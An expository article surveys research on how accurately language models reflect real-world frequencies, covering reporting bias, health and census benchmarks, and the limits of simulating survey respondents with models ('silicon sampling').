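Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since hardly anyone writes about a laptop that buys a teacher, but a boy who tutors his nanny makes a good story. It can't be the whole explanation, because the second kind of pair is also harder. People rated the two sentences in those pairs as much closer in plausibility. Larger models did better on them, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, didn't close the gap.

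Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, ran a harder version on 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They compared an unlikely event, such as a guest discovering the cure for a disease, with an impossible one that uses a word related to the topic, such as the medication discovering the cure. No model did better than chance, and many did worse. In a separate series of models of different sizes, neither more parameters nor more training raised the score above chance. The models' probabilities depended heavily on whether a word fitted the topic. This is a different problem from reporting bias, but it also makes a sentence's probability a poor measure of how often the event happens.

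A model may nevertheless contain better information than these probabilities suggest. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers that models compute internally when they process a sentence. They took pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling a drink with fire, subtracted one set of numbers from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a direction inside the model that separates probable events from impossible ones, and they found directions for the other distinctions in the same way. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions sorted new sentences as well as the sentence probabilities did, or better. This was also true of sentences with misleading related words, including some from the same source that Michaelov and colleagues used. The distinction between improbable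 and impossible events was the last to emerge in training.

Newer assistants have similar trouble with facts that are too obvious to state. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 questions that each hide an obstacle. In the opening example, a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and several models recommend walking. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it noticed the obstacle and rejected the plan in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%.

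These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that a strong model got wrong. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting details and asked about the obstacle directly, the models often gave the right answer, so gaps in the training text don't fully explain the failures. Text may rarely mention that a car has to be at the car wash, but the models had enough information to work it out.

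### Facts that leave traces in text

Text reflects some real-world statistics that few writers set out to report. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near each other, in this case in Common Crawl text. They measured whether each occupation's name was closer to female or male words, and compared the result with the share of women in that occupation in American labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90.

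Nikhil Garg and colleagues found a weaker match in 2018 with word vectors trained on Google News. The gender associations of occupation words explained about half of the variation in women's share of those occupations. In older texts, these associations changed over the twentieth century along with women's employment.

Pronouns probably explain much of this. A writer may specify "male nurse" because it seems unusual, and leave out "female" because readers assume it. But anyone who writes several sentences about a particular nurse will usually need "he" or "she", regardless of which sex is more common in the job. The reporting rates for the two sexes are then nearly equal, so they almost cancel in the formula. The match is still imperfect, since writers may use "she" for an imaginary nurse out of habit. A high correlation means only that occupations with more women tend to have more female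 associations. To convert an association into a percentage of women, we would need official figures for at least some occupations.

Text also contains information about geography, because people often mention nearby cities together. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used this pattern to recover the approximate positions of American cities from text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later looked for location information inside Llama 2 models. Using places with known coordinates, they fitted a simple formula that converts a model's internal numbers into latitude and longitude, then tested it on other places. For the largest model, the formula explained about 91% of the variation in where places around the world are, but it did much worse within New York City. Some of this information may come from pages that state coordinates. The result also doesn't mean that the model would give the right coordinates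 if asked.

Gordon and Van Durme list phrases that imply ordinary facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns of this kind to estimate how often people do everyday things. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day. Such clues give rough categories rather than percentages, and they have their own biases. Even in passing references, "plane that crashed" is more common than "plane that landed".

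Official statistics avoid the problem, because an agency's table of deaths counts each death once, whether it was dramatic or not. Within the table, the reporting rate is the same for heart disease and murder. A model that has learned from such tables could state the right figure for heart disease and still fill its crime stories with murders. (Direct tests against national statistics show how often models get such figures right.)

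For many everyday events, however, there is no table of how often they happen, and there are few clues. Most people who arrive on time never mention it, and we can't calculate their number from the number who write that they were late. To find out, someone would have to ask people or watch them arrive.

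## How well do models know real-world statistics when tested?

Government surveys record how many people smoke, own a home or have diabetes, so researchers can check a model's estimates against measured frequencies. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this for the United States in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a 45-year-old woman who is always tired asks a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes, given her body mass index and that she doesn't smoke. A good answer has to start from how common diabetes is among women like her.

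### Altman's remark and the curse of dimensionality

Plečko and colleagues set out to test a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to VentureBeat, Altman wrote in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that "humanity discovered an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". Plečko and colleagues quote him in a paraphrased form, as saying that humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions. His claim is about what an algorithm can learn from the data it receives, which for a language model is text, not the population itself. The benchmark therefore tests a stronger claim than Altman's, though many chatbot users probably take that stronger claim for granted.

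Against this optimism, Plečko and colleagues set a result from statistics known as the curse of dimensionality. Suppose we want to estimate how some outcome depends on $d$ characteristics, and we know only that the relationship is smooth. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that with $n$ observations, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

$$n^{-1/(2+d)}$$

Halving the error takes $2^3 = 8$ times as much data with one characteristic and $2^7 = 128$ times as much with five. The number of groups also grows quickly, since five characteristics with five categories each define 3,125 groups.

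Stone's result describes the worst case, and real relationships are often simpler. If diabetes becomes more common with age in much the same way among men and women, data on one sex helps estimate the rate for the other. How much the curse matters in practice is therefore an empirical question.

### Ten sources and 169 tasks

The benchmark uses ten public datasets that describe the US population:

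| Source | Subjects of the tasks |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Employment, pay, education |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) | Diabetes, body mass index, alcohol |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System | Exercise, diabetes, blood pressure, depression and other conditions |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | Medical spending, visits, insurance |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Alcohol, cigarettes, illegal drugs |
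| Survey of Consumer Finances | Food spending, home ownership, assets, debt |
| General Social Survey | Political views, party |
| Department of Education | Sex of graduates by type of degree |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Sex and race by occupation |
| FBI arrest statistics | Sex and race by type of crime |

Each task covers one outcome for every group in a breakdown. In 75 of the 169 tasks, the breakdown uses one characteristic, as in diabetes by state. The other 94 use two to five characteristics, as in depression by age, sex, race and income. These 94 come from four of the surveys, and all have yes/no outcomes.

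The researchers ask each question in two forms. To read the model's output distribution, they ask about one person, for example whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. They rescale the model's probabilities for the two letters to sum to one. If A has a probability of 0.01 and B has 0.03, the model's figure for marijuana use among 16-year-olds is 25%. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so they average over different answer orders.

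To get a stated estimate, the researchers ask the model for the probability that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The model chooses from 22 options: 0%, 100%, and twenty ranges of five percentage points each. The researchers take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability and use the middle of its range as the estimate.

### The scoring rule

The score compares the model's error with that of a crude guess:

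$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}},\ 0\right)$$

To calculate $D$, the researchers add up the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of each answer, then average over the groups, weighted by size. One crude guess gives every answer the same probability. For the 94 tasks with several characteristics, there is another, which is 0% for every group if the outcome applies to at most half of the population and 100% otherwise. Whichever guess is closer to the truth sets the zero point. (A model gets 100 if its error is no larger than the survey's own sampling error.)

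Suppose 30% of a group has done something and the model's estimate is 40%. The model is off by 0.1 on both "yes" and "no", so $D_{\text{model}}$ is 0.2. A guess of 50% is off by 0.2 on each, so $D_{\text{guess}}$ is 0.4. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.4), or 50.

The same error of ten percentage points can also score 0:

| True share | Model's figure | Closest crude guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
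| 30% | 40% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 45% | 35% | 50% | 0 |

A model can therefore score 0 even if it knows something about the subject, because a crude guess is sometimes hard to beat.

### Scores, and a baseline that knows one number

The best average scores of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) were low:

| Form of the question | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
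|---|---|---|
| About one person, reading the answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the percentage | 41 | 33 |

Plečko and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, for percentages on 63 of the 94 harder tasks. Both did better than the open-weight models. But a baseline that gives every group in a task the true national figure, such as the share of all adults with diabetes, scored 46 on the same tasks. The researchers say that all the models would have scored close to 0 if this baseline had set the zero point.

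That sounds damning, but a model can score below this baseline and still know how groups differ. Suppose a population has three age groups of equal size, with these invented rates of diabetes:

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 4% | 12% | 24% | |
| Baseline | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 47 |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 35% | 38 |

The model's estimates correctly show diabetes becoming more common with age, but they are all too high, so the model scores lower than the baseline. The baseline has the advantage of using the survey's exact average. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found a similar pattern in opinion surveys. Models captured some of the differences between groups in 134 of 164 comparisons, but they were more accurate than a baseline without demographic information in only seven.

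### Do these scores show that models lack the knowledge?

Scores of 41 and 33 are well above zero, so the models contain some information about these populations, even if it is too little to rely on. Plečko and colleagues go further than these results support when they conclude that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions", meaning how often things occur together in a population. They add that this limits what models can work out about cause and effect, because estimating the effect of a treatment usually starts from such distributions.

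The tested models are also a poor guide to what current models know, because most of the open-weight ones had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025.

The scores of 22 and 17 are even weaker evidence of what models know, because they come from questions about one person. If 30% of a group has done something, the best answer about an unknown member of the group is "no". A model that puts 98% of its probability on "no" gets a score of 0, even if it would answer "30%" when asked for the percentage. The best average for one characteristic nearly doubled when the researchers asked for the percentage. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o described a distribution far more accurately than it sampled from it.

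*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) used four models to simulate 28,800 patient responses to a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. In every demographic group with comparable NHANES data, the simulated scores were too high by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The simulated population was therefore far more depressed than Americans are, even though each patient could look believable alone. These results don't show whether the same models could have stated the true average.

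Scores also varied by source, and were highest for arrests, census data, university degrees and occupations. For arrests, degrees and occupations, the agencies publish the same breakdowns on their websites, so the models may have learned from those tables. Plečko and colleagues doubt that memorisation mattered much, because they found no link between how certain a model was and how well it scored. But they were testing for memorised questions and answers, and a model that had read the figures in a table wouldn't necessarily be more certain when choosing among lettered options.

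As for the curse of dimensionality, scores didn't fall steadily as the number of characteristics rose from two to five. The drop from 41 to 33 may have other causes, since the harder tasks come from fewer surveys and are scored against an extra crude guess. Their "true" values are also less certain, because small groups contain few respondents and the researchers had to estimate the rates with a statistical model.

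### Training on life stories and searching the web

In one experiment, Plečko and colleagues created a corpus with almost no reporting bias. They drew 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and another 2,500 from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. They then instructed Google's Gemma 3 27B to write a short story about each person, mentioning every recorded fact exactly once. One story is about Ethan, a 22-year-old who works in a bookshop and has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. People like him appear in this corpus about as often as they do in the survey.

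The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories, but the models improved little. On the drug-use tasks with one characteristic, Llama's stated percentages improved in six of ten tasks and Mistral's in three. With several characteristics, both models scored 0 on all 33 tasks before and after training. Their answers about individual people hardly improved either, although the stories contained the right frequencies. On the health survey, some scores rose and others fell.

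Part of the problem may be that there were too few stories. Splitting 2,500 people into 160 groups leaves about 16 in each, and a share estimated from 16 people has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. But 2,500 people are enough to estimate an overall share to within about two points, so the number of stories can't explain the weak results on simple tasks. Putting the right frequencies into the text was not enough, at least for small models and a small amount of training.

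Web access didn't help either. The researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. Eight of these tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. The scoring rule probably explains part of the result. Roughly half of American adults have tried marijuana, so a guess of 50% is already close for many groups, and more than nine in ten Americans have health insurance, so a guess of 100% is close too. Web pages also seldom report marijuana use by combinations of traits, such as education and race together. The test therefore shows little about whether a search helps with a single published figure, which is much easier to find.

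### How many people is an estimate worth?

A model's accuracy is easier to understand as the size of an equally accurate random sample than as a score out of 100. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated 178 statistics from NHANES, job listings on Glassdoor and company data from PitchBook. Of these, 159 describe subgroups that meet one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Hardly anyone has probably published such figures, so a model has to work them out from related knowledge.

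The researchers asked each model for its best estimate and its uncertainty, then compared the estimate with the average of a few cases drawn at random from the same subgroup. Overall, the models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five cases. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than the sample average did.

| Source | Against 5 cases | Against 10 | Against 20 | Against 30 |
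|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES (health) | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| PitchBook (companies) | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

On health, the model did about as well as a sample of 10 to 20 people. The company figures hardly change with sample size, perhaps because a few huge companies dominate the averages, so even 30 cases provide little information.

An estimate worth five cases is useful to someone who has little data. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's estimate with the sample, the result was closer to the truth than the sample alone in 50 to 82% of comparisons. A model's stated uncertainty was a good sign of its accuracy only for the health data. Changing the temperature, the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference. These models, too, date from 2025 or earlier.

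### Population shares from voters' names

Newer models can produce population figures that are very close to a census, but by a different route. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used voter rolls from six countries. He gave a model each voter's name and region, asked it to choose the person's religion or ethnic group from a list, and counted the results. These are some of the shares he obtained with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash:

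| Country and group | Census | Share from names |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindu | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| India, Muslim | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Armenia, Yezidi | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Uganda, Baganda | 16.5% | 24.7% |
| Uganda, Banyankole | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Costa Rica, Indigenous | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The close match in India isn't evidence that the model knows how many Indians are Hindu. The voter roll supplies the frequencies, because it lists each voter once, and the model only has to know what a name suggests. In effect, Dasanaike replaced the biased sample of people who write online with something close to a full count of adults. (Voter rolls leave out children and unregistered adults, so a small gap from the census is to be expected.)

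The method fails where names don't distinguish the groups. Suppose group A makes up 60% of a country and group B 40%, and half of each group have names that are common in both. A model that assigns every ambiguous name to the larger group will count 80% as A and 20% as B. Each guess is the best available for that person, but every error adds to A's share. Dasanaike suggests this is why models overestimate the largest groups in Uganda. Many Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names, and none of the five models he compared identified more than a small fraction of them.

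Accuracy also depends on the model and its settings. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus estimated the Hindu share of India at 65.6%. In an American test with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% correctly by race with reasoning off. With reasoning set to high, it labelled 91% of the voters White and classified 33% correctly.

### Nigeria, Africa and Mississippi

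Most of these tests concern the United States, which people write about more than almost any other country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions cover official population and health statistics, such as the number of children per woman. Nigerian specialists wrote them in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba and translated them into English.

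When asked in English, the models were right on average 50% of the time about the United States, 49% about the United Kingdom and 20% about Nigeria. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66 to 79% on the American and British questions but only 28 or 29% on the Nigerian ones. Asking in Yoruba instead of English lowered the average by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries. Scores hardly changed when the researchers asked in Nigerian languages but let the models answer in English, so the main obstacle is that the models don't know the figures.

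These percentages aren't comparable with scores on the American benchmark, which gives partial credit. Afolabi and colleagues accept rounded figures but give no credit for other near misses. Also, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report on 2024, published in 2025, so a model that hasn't learned that report will fail most of the test. The researchers argue that the models' age isn't to blame, because answers about the 2006 census were no better, at 9% correct, but only three questions draw on that census.

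A wider test supports their main finding. Claude Opus 5 answered questions in English about all 54 African countries and got 96% right on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Models seem to have difficulty with numbers in general. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a test on American counties, in which models got 56.8% of narrative questions right but less than 15.5% of numerical ones. With Nigerian statistics, models have this difficulty and also a shortage of text about the country.

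Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the format of the statistics is to blame. All the figures are public, but many are in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mostly of ordinary prose. This explanation is plausible but untested, and some newer corpora, such as Dolma 3, include many PDFs, though mainly academic ones. The similar scores for Britain and the United States show that the amount of text isn't the only factor, since far more of the web is about the United States. Perhaps people quote both countries' main statistics so often that further repetition adds little.

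The gap is smaller for everyday customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared the estimates of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with measured norms. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 within Western societies and 0.76 to 0.79 within African ones.

Accuracy also varies within the United States. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) used GPT and Gemini models to generate health-survey answers for Colorado and Mississippi. The error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 when two distributions are identical), averaged 0.022 and 0.026 for Colorado and 0.031 and 0.046 for Mississippi, where people are poorer and in worse health. In both states, the models underestimated the share of people without health insurance.

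### Which figures are models likely to know?

People quote some official figures far more often than others. The national rate of diabetes appears in thousands of articles, while the rate among 45-year-old women with a particular body mass index may appear in none. The evidence suggests that models are most reliable on single published figures that many people repeat. The Nigerian results show that publishing a figure isn't enough to make models reliable on it.

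The evidence that breakdowns are harder is less direct, because none of these tests added characteristics one at a time while keeping everything else the same. *Beyond Facts* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which models read a set of YouTube comments about films and music and estimated how common various opinions were among them. The models generally did better on overall shares than on shares within a group or combinations of opinions, even though the prompt contained all the comments they needed. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in counting by group, which more training text about the subject wouldn't necessarily fix.

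It makes sense to ask a model directly for a well-known national percentage rather than infer it from the model's answers about individual people. For a breakdown by several characteristics, the original survey is a better source. The datasets behind the American benchmark are public, so an assistant that can run code could download them and count the answers.

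## Can a model's answers stand in for public opinion?

Most questions of opinion have no published figure for a model to learn. Surveys could supply one, but they are expensive, and fewer people answer them than in the past. Some researchers and market research companies therefore use a language model to simulate respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They give the model a description of a person and a survey question, record the answer, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions.

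### Why describing a person might help

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real respondents to a long-running American election survey and compared the model's answers with the respondents' own. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents had an average 39.1% probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey.

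The method is meant to correct for skews in the corpus. In the mixture formula, a description in the prompt gives more weight to authors who fit it. The researcher then weights the model's answers for each group by the group's size in a survey or census, rather than its share of the web text. Pollsters reweight in the same way, but with each group's poll result instead of the model's answers.

Suppose 70% of young people and 30% of old people support a law, and the two groups are equally large, so true support is 50%. If young people wrote 90% of the text about the law, support in that text would be 66%. But if a model answers correctly for each age group, weighting its answers by population gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, even though it learned from the skewed text.

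This works only if the old people who write about the law think like those who don't. Reweighting requires the same assumption. The model must also link the description to the right text. Few web pages state the author's age, income and education, and much of the text that mentions old people is written by younger people. A model may therefore learn what others say about a group instead of what its members think.

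Some early results were encouraging. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes how Kozlowski and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 trained on text published up to October 2019, before the pandemic. The model matched the differences between American parties on COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. These results concern differences between parties and average effects, which a model can get right without reproducing the range of opinions in a population.

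### Which groups did early models resemble?

A model also produces opinions when the prompt doesn't assign it a persona. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

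Their score accounts for the order of the options. It measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divides this by the longest possible move, and subtracts the result from 1. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

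Each of the 60 groups was closer to overall public opinion than any of the models was. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. All the models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

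The people who rated answers for OpenAI may explain part of this shift. Most were young and had a college degree, and almost none were over 65. But this is only a correlation, and AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model towards liberal views. The lean also varied by topic, and even OpenAI's generally liberal models were closest to conservatives on religion. All nine models are several generations old, so these results don't show the politics of current assistants.

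Post-training also narrowed the answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approving of Joe Biden. Its answers had moved towards the most common view among liberals and moderates, and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups. Santurkar and colleagues then told the models which of 22 groups to represent on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved closer to each group by a similar, modest amount, so the groups they had represented worst remained the worst represented.

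In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The model's default answers were closer to public opinion in some countries than in others. Naming a country in the prompt changed the answers but didn't make them match public opinion there. Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that the default answers of five GPT models were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country improved the match for most of the 107 countries and territories they studied.

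### Three ways to misrepresent a population

A single score for similarity can hide what is wrong with a simulation. Suppose a country has two equally large regions, and people rate their government from 0 to 10. Each simulation in this invented example has one fault:

| | Average in the north | Average in the south | National average | Standard deviation within each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
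| Real population | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Simulation with the wrong average | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Simulation with too little spread | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Simulation with the wrong differences between groups | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

Someone who checked only the national average would reject one of these simulations and accept the other two.

A study of Singapore found clear errors in both averages and spread with a recent model. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 play each of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey 30 times, using 14 facts about each person. The model answered eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether various kinds of behaviour can be justified. These are some of the results on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always):

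| Behaviour | Average in the survey | Simulated average | Standard deviation in the survey | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Homosexuality | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Divorce | 4.1 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Benefit fraud | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Across all 27 questions, the simulated averages were off by 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations. Although the simulation contains 60,360 interviews, the average of just four or five randomly chosen Singaporeans would typically be about as accurate. The simulated answers also had less than a quarter of the spread of the real ones. For example, every simulated respondent said that benefit fraud is never justifiable, while real Singaporeans disagreed about it. Only about 40% of the simulated answers matched those of the real person being simulated.

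The "superiority" in the title refers to speed. "Fast" sampling puts all the questions into one prompt, while "slow" sampling uses a new prompt for each question or small block. Fast sampling took 50 hours instead of 335 and was no less accurate. Lam and colleagues still consider simulated samples of Singaporean opinion "exploratory instruments at best".

Too little spread isn't peculiar to language models. In Taiwan, Ku and colleagues compared three of them with a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, which they trained on answers from about 960 real respondents. The random forest's predictions kept 72% of the real standard deviation, and those of the two most accurate language models about 85%. Any method that gives its best guess for each person leaves out the variation it can't predict. (The language models had some help, because the prompt included the population's overall answers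 to each question.)

### Describing a split without reproducing it

Suppose 55% of a town's residents want to close the centre to cars and 45% don't. A model may state these percentages correctly when a researcher asks for them. But if the researcher asks how one resident would answer, "yes" is always the better guess. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 97%, then 1,000 simulated interviews will show almost no disagreement, with about 970 supporters at temperature 1 and 1,000 at temperature 0.

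Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. They also measured the probabilities the models gave the options when answering as a member of the group. On the World Values Survey, the stated percentages were closer to the real answers. On the similarity scale introduced by Santurkar and colleagues, three open-weight models averaged 0.84 to 0.88 for stated percentages and 0.77 to 0.80 for answer probabilities.

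Most of this advantage comes from how evenly the answers are spread across the options. Evenness runs from 0, where one option gets everything, to 1, where all options get the same share. Across three sets of opinion questions and six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 0.75 for people, 0.85 for the models' stated percentages and 0.32 for their answer probabilities. The models overstated disagreement when they described a group and greatly understated it when they answered as a member.

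The two methods can also disagree about which answer is the most popular. Across the three open-weight models, they favoured different answers on an average of 37% of World Values Survey questions. In the town example, a model might state that 55% of residents support the closure and then answer "no" for a typical resident. Neither method was clearly better at finding the most common human answer. On average, their top answers were about equally close to it.

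A good score for stated percentages isn't always evidence of knowledge. When the researchers asked OLMo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, its figures matched Mongolian respondents' answers more closely than those of 64 of the other 65 countries and regions, though the model had seen hardly any Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had split almost evenly among the options, so a model that spread its percentages widely would match them without knowing anything about Mongolia.

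### Exaggerated and misplaced group differences

A model that always gives the most likely answer also distorts the differences between groups. Suppose the residents of the town fall into two equally large groups, whether we divide them by car ownership or by sex, and the model knows the majority view in each group. At temperature 0, the results depend on which fact the description includes:

| Fact in the description | Real support in each group | Simulated support in each group | Simulated support in the town |
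|---|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | 40% of owners, 70% of others | 0% of owners, 100% of others | 50% |
| Sex | 52% of men, 58% of women | 100% of men, 100% of women | 100% |

The gap between car owners and non-owners grows from 30 points to 100, while the gap between men and women disappears. A simulation can therefore exaggerate polarisation between groups on opposite sides of an issue and remove the differences between groups on the same side.

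In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 play 7,530 respondents to American election surveys from 2016 and 2020, and found that it exaggerated polarisation. The model rated its feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its overall averages looked reasonable, each falling within one standard deviation of the human average. But simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were too extreme in a similar way. These errors were often 10 to 20 points. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) attributes them to stereotypes amplified by the descriptions of respondents. The town example shows that the same pattern can arise without any false belief about a group, if a model gives each group's majority view too often.

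The problem extends beyond politics. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 kinds of music they liked. In the 554,940 simulated sets of answers, the simulated people liked more kinds of music than the real ones did, and the differences by sex and race were caricatures of the real differences. The simulated answers also showed outdated links between class and taste.

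*Population Fidelity* tests whether models show differences between the groups that actually differ. It covers eight models, from older ones such as Mixtral to GPT-5.6 Terra, and four World Values Survey questions, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. It divides respondents in five countries into more than 600 groups by characteristics such as age, education and marital status. Different versions of the models and two ways of reading their answers bring the total to 164 combinations tested.

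The models had a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1. A baseline that gave every group the same average answer scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and only seven of the 164 combinations beat it. Although the baseline used the survey's own average, its score shows that predictions can be highly accurate for each group without reflecting how groups differ.

To test that knowledge directly, the researchers compared every pair of groups, using a rank correlation to check whether pairs that were further apart in the survey were also further apart in the model's answers. The correlation was positive in 134 of the 164 combinations, but the median across all of them was only 0.06, which is too weak to be of much practical use.

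Among the models as released, 43 of 52 combinations had too little difference between groups and nine had too much. Only one of those nine had a correlation above 0.1. Making a model respond more strongly to the description would not be enough, because most of the added differences could be between the wrong groups.

### Countries rather than individuals

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested, in a larger European sample, which part of a respondent's description affects a model's answers. It used 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as these respondents, given different amounts of information about them.

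For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the real and simulated country averages. The median correlation was −0.03 when Qwen's prompt included only age, sex and year of birth, and 0.52 when it also included the country's name. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while a full description with 20 facts gave 0.44. The model was clearly using the name, because a false one gave worse results than none.

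The personal details barely improved the language model's predictions of how people in the same country differed. The median correlation between real and simulated answers within a country was at most 0.03. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the facts did contain some information. When Wang ran the same simulation twice, 95% of the variation within countries was random differences between runs. In effect, the language model's answers were a country-level estimate plus noise. That estimate could come from survey results, news or national stereotypes, and the experiment doesn't show which.

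The model even ranked countries backwards on some questions, with a correlation of −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The survey codes agreement with a low number on this question, but the prompt gave the range of numbers without saying what they meant. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words in a further test, including the country's name improved the answers to eight of ten such questions. With numbers alone, it had generally made the answers worse. Some apparent gaps in the model's knowledge therefore arose because it misinterpreted the scale.

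A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries doesn't need the model. The average of a country's neighbours had a correlation of 0.55 with the real results and an error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen with the full description had a correlation of 0.44 and an error of 0.180. Larger models may know more about each country, but the Singapore results suggest that even a much stronger model can have large errors in averages and spread.

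### What each failure rules out

If the average is wrong, we can't use a simulation to estimate how many people support a policy or to forecast a close vote. It might still rank countries correctly if the error is about the same everywhere. In the European test, though, Qwen's answers were too high by 0.36 points on average in Finland and by 1.40 in Bulgaria, so researchers would have to check for each question whether the error is similar across countries. Wang considers such rankings suitable only for exploration, and only for topics where a model has passed a comparison with real data.

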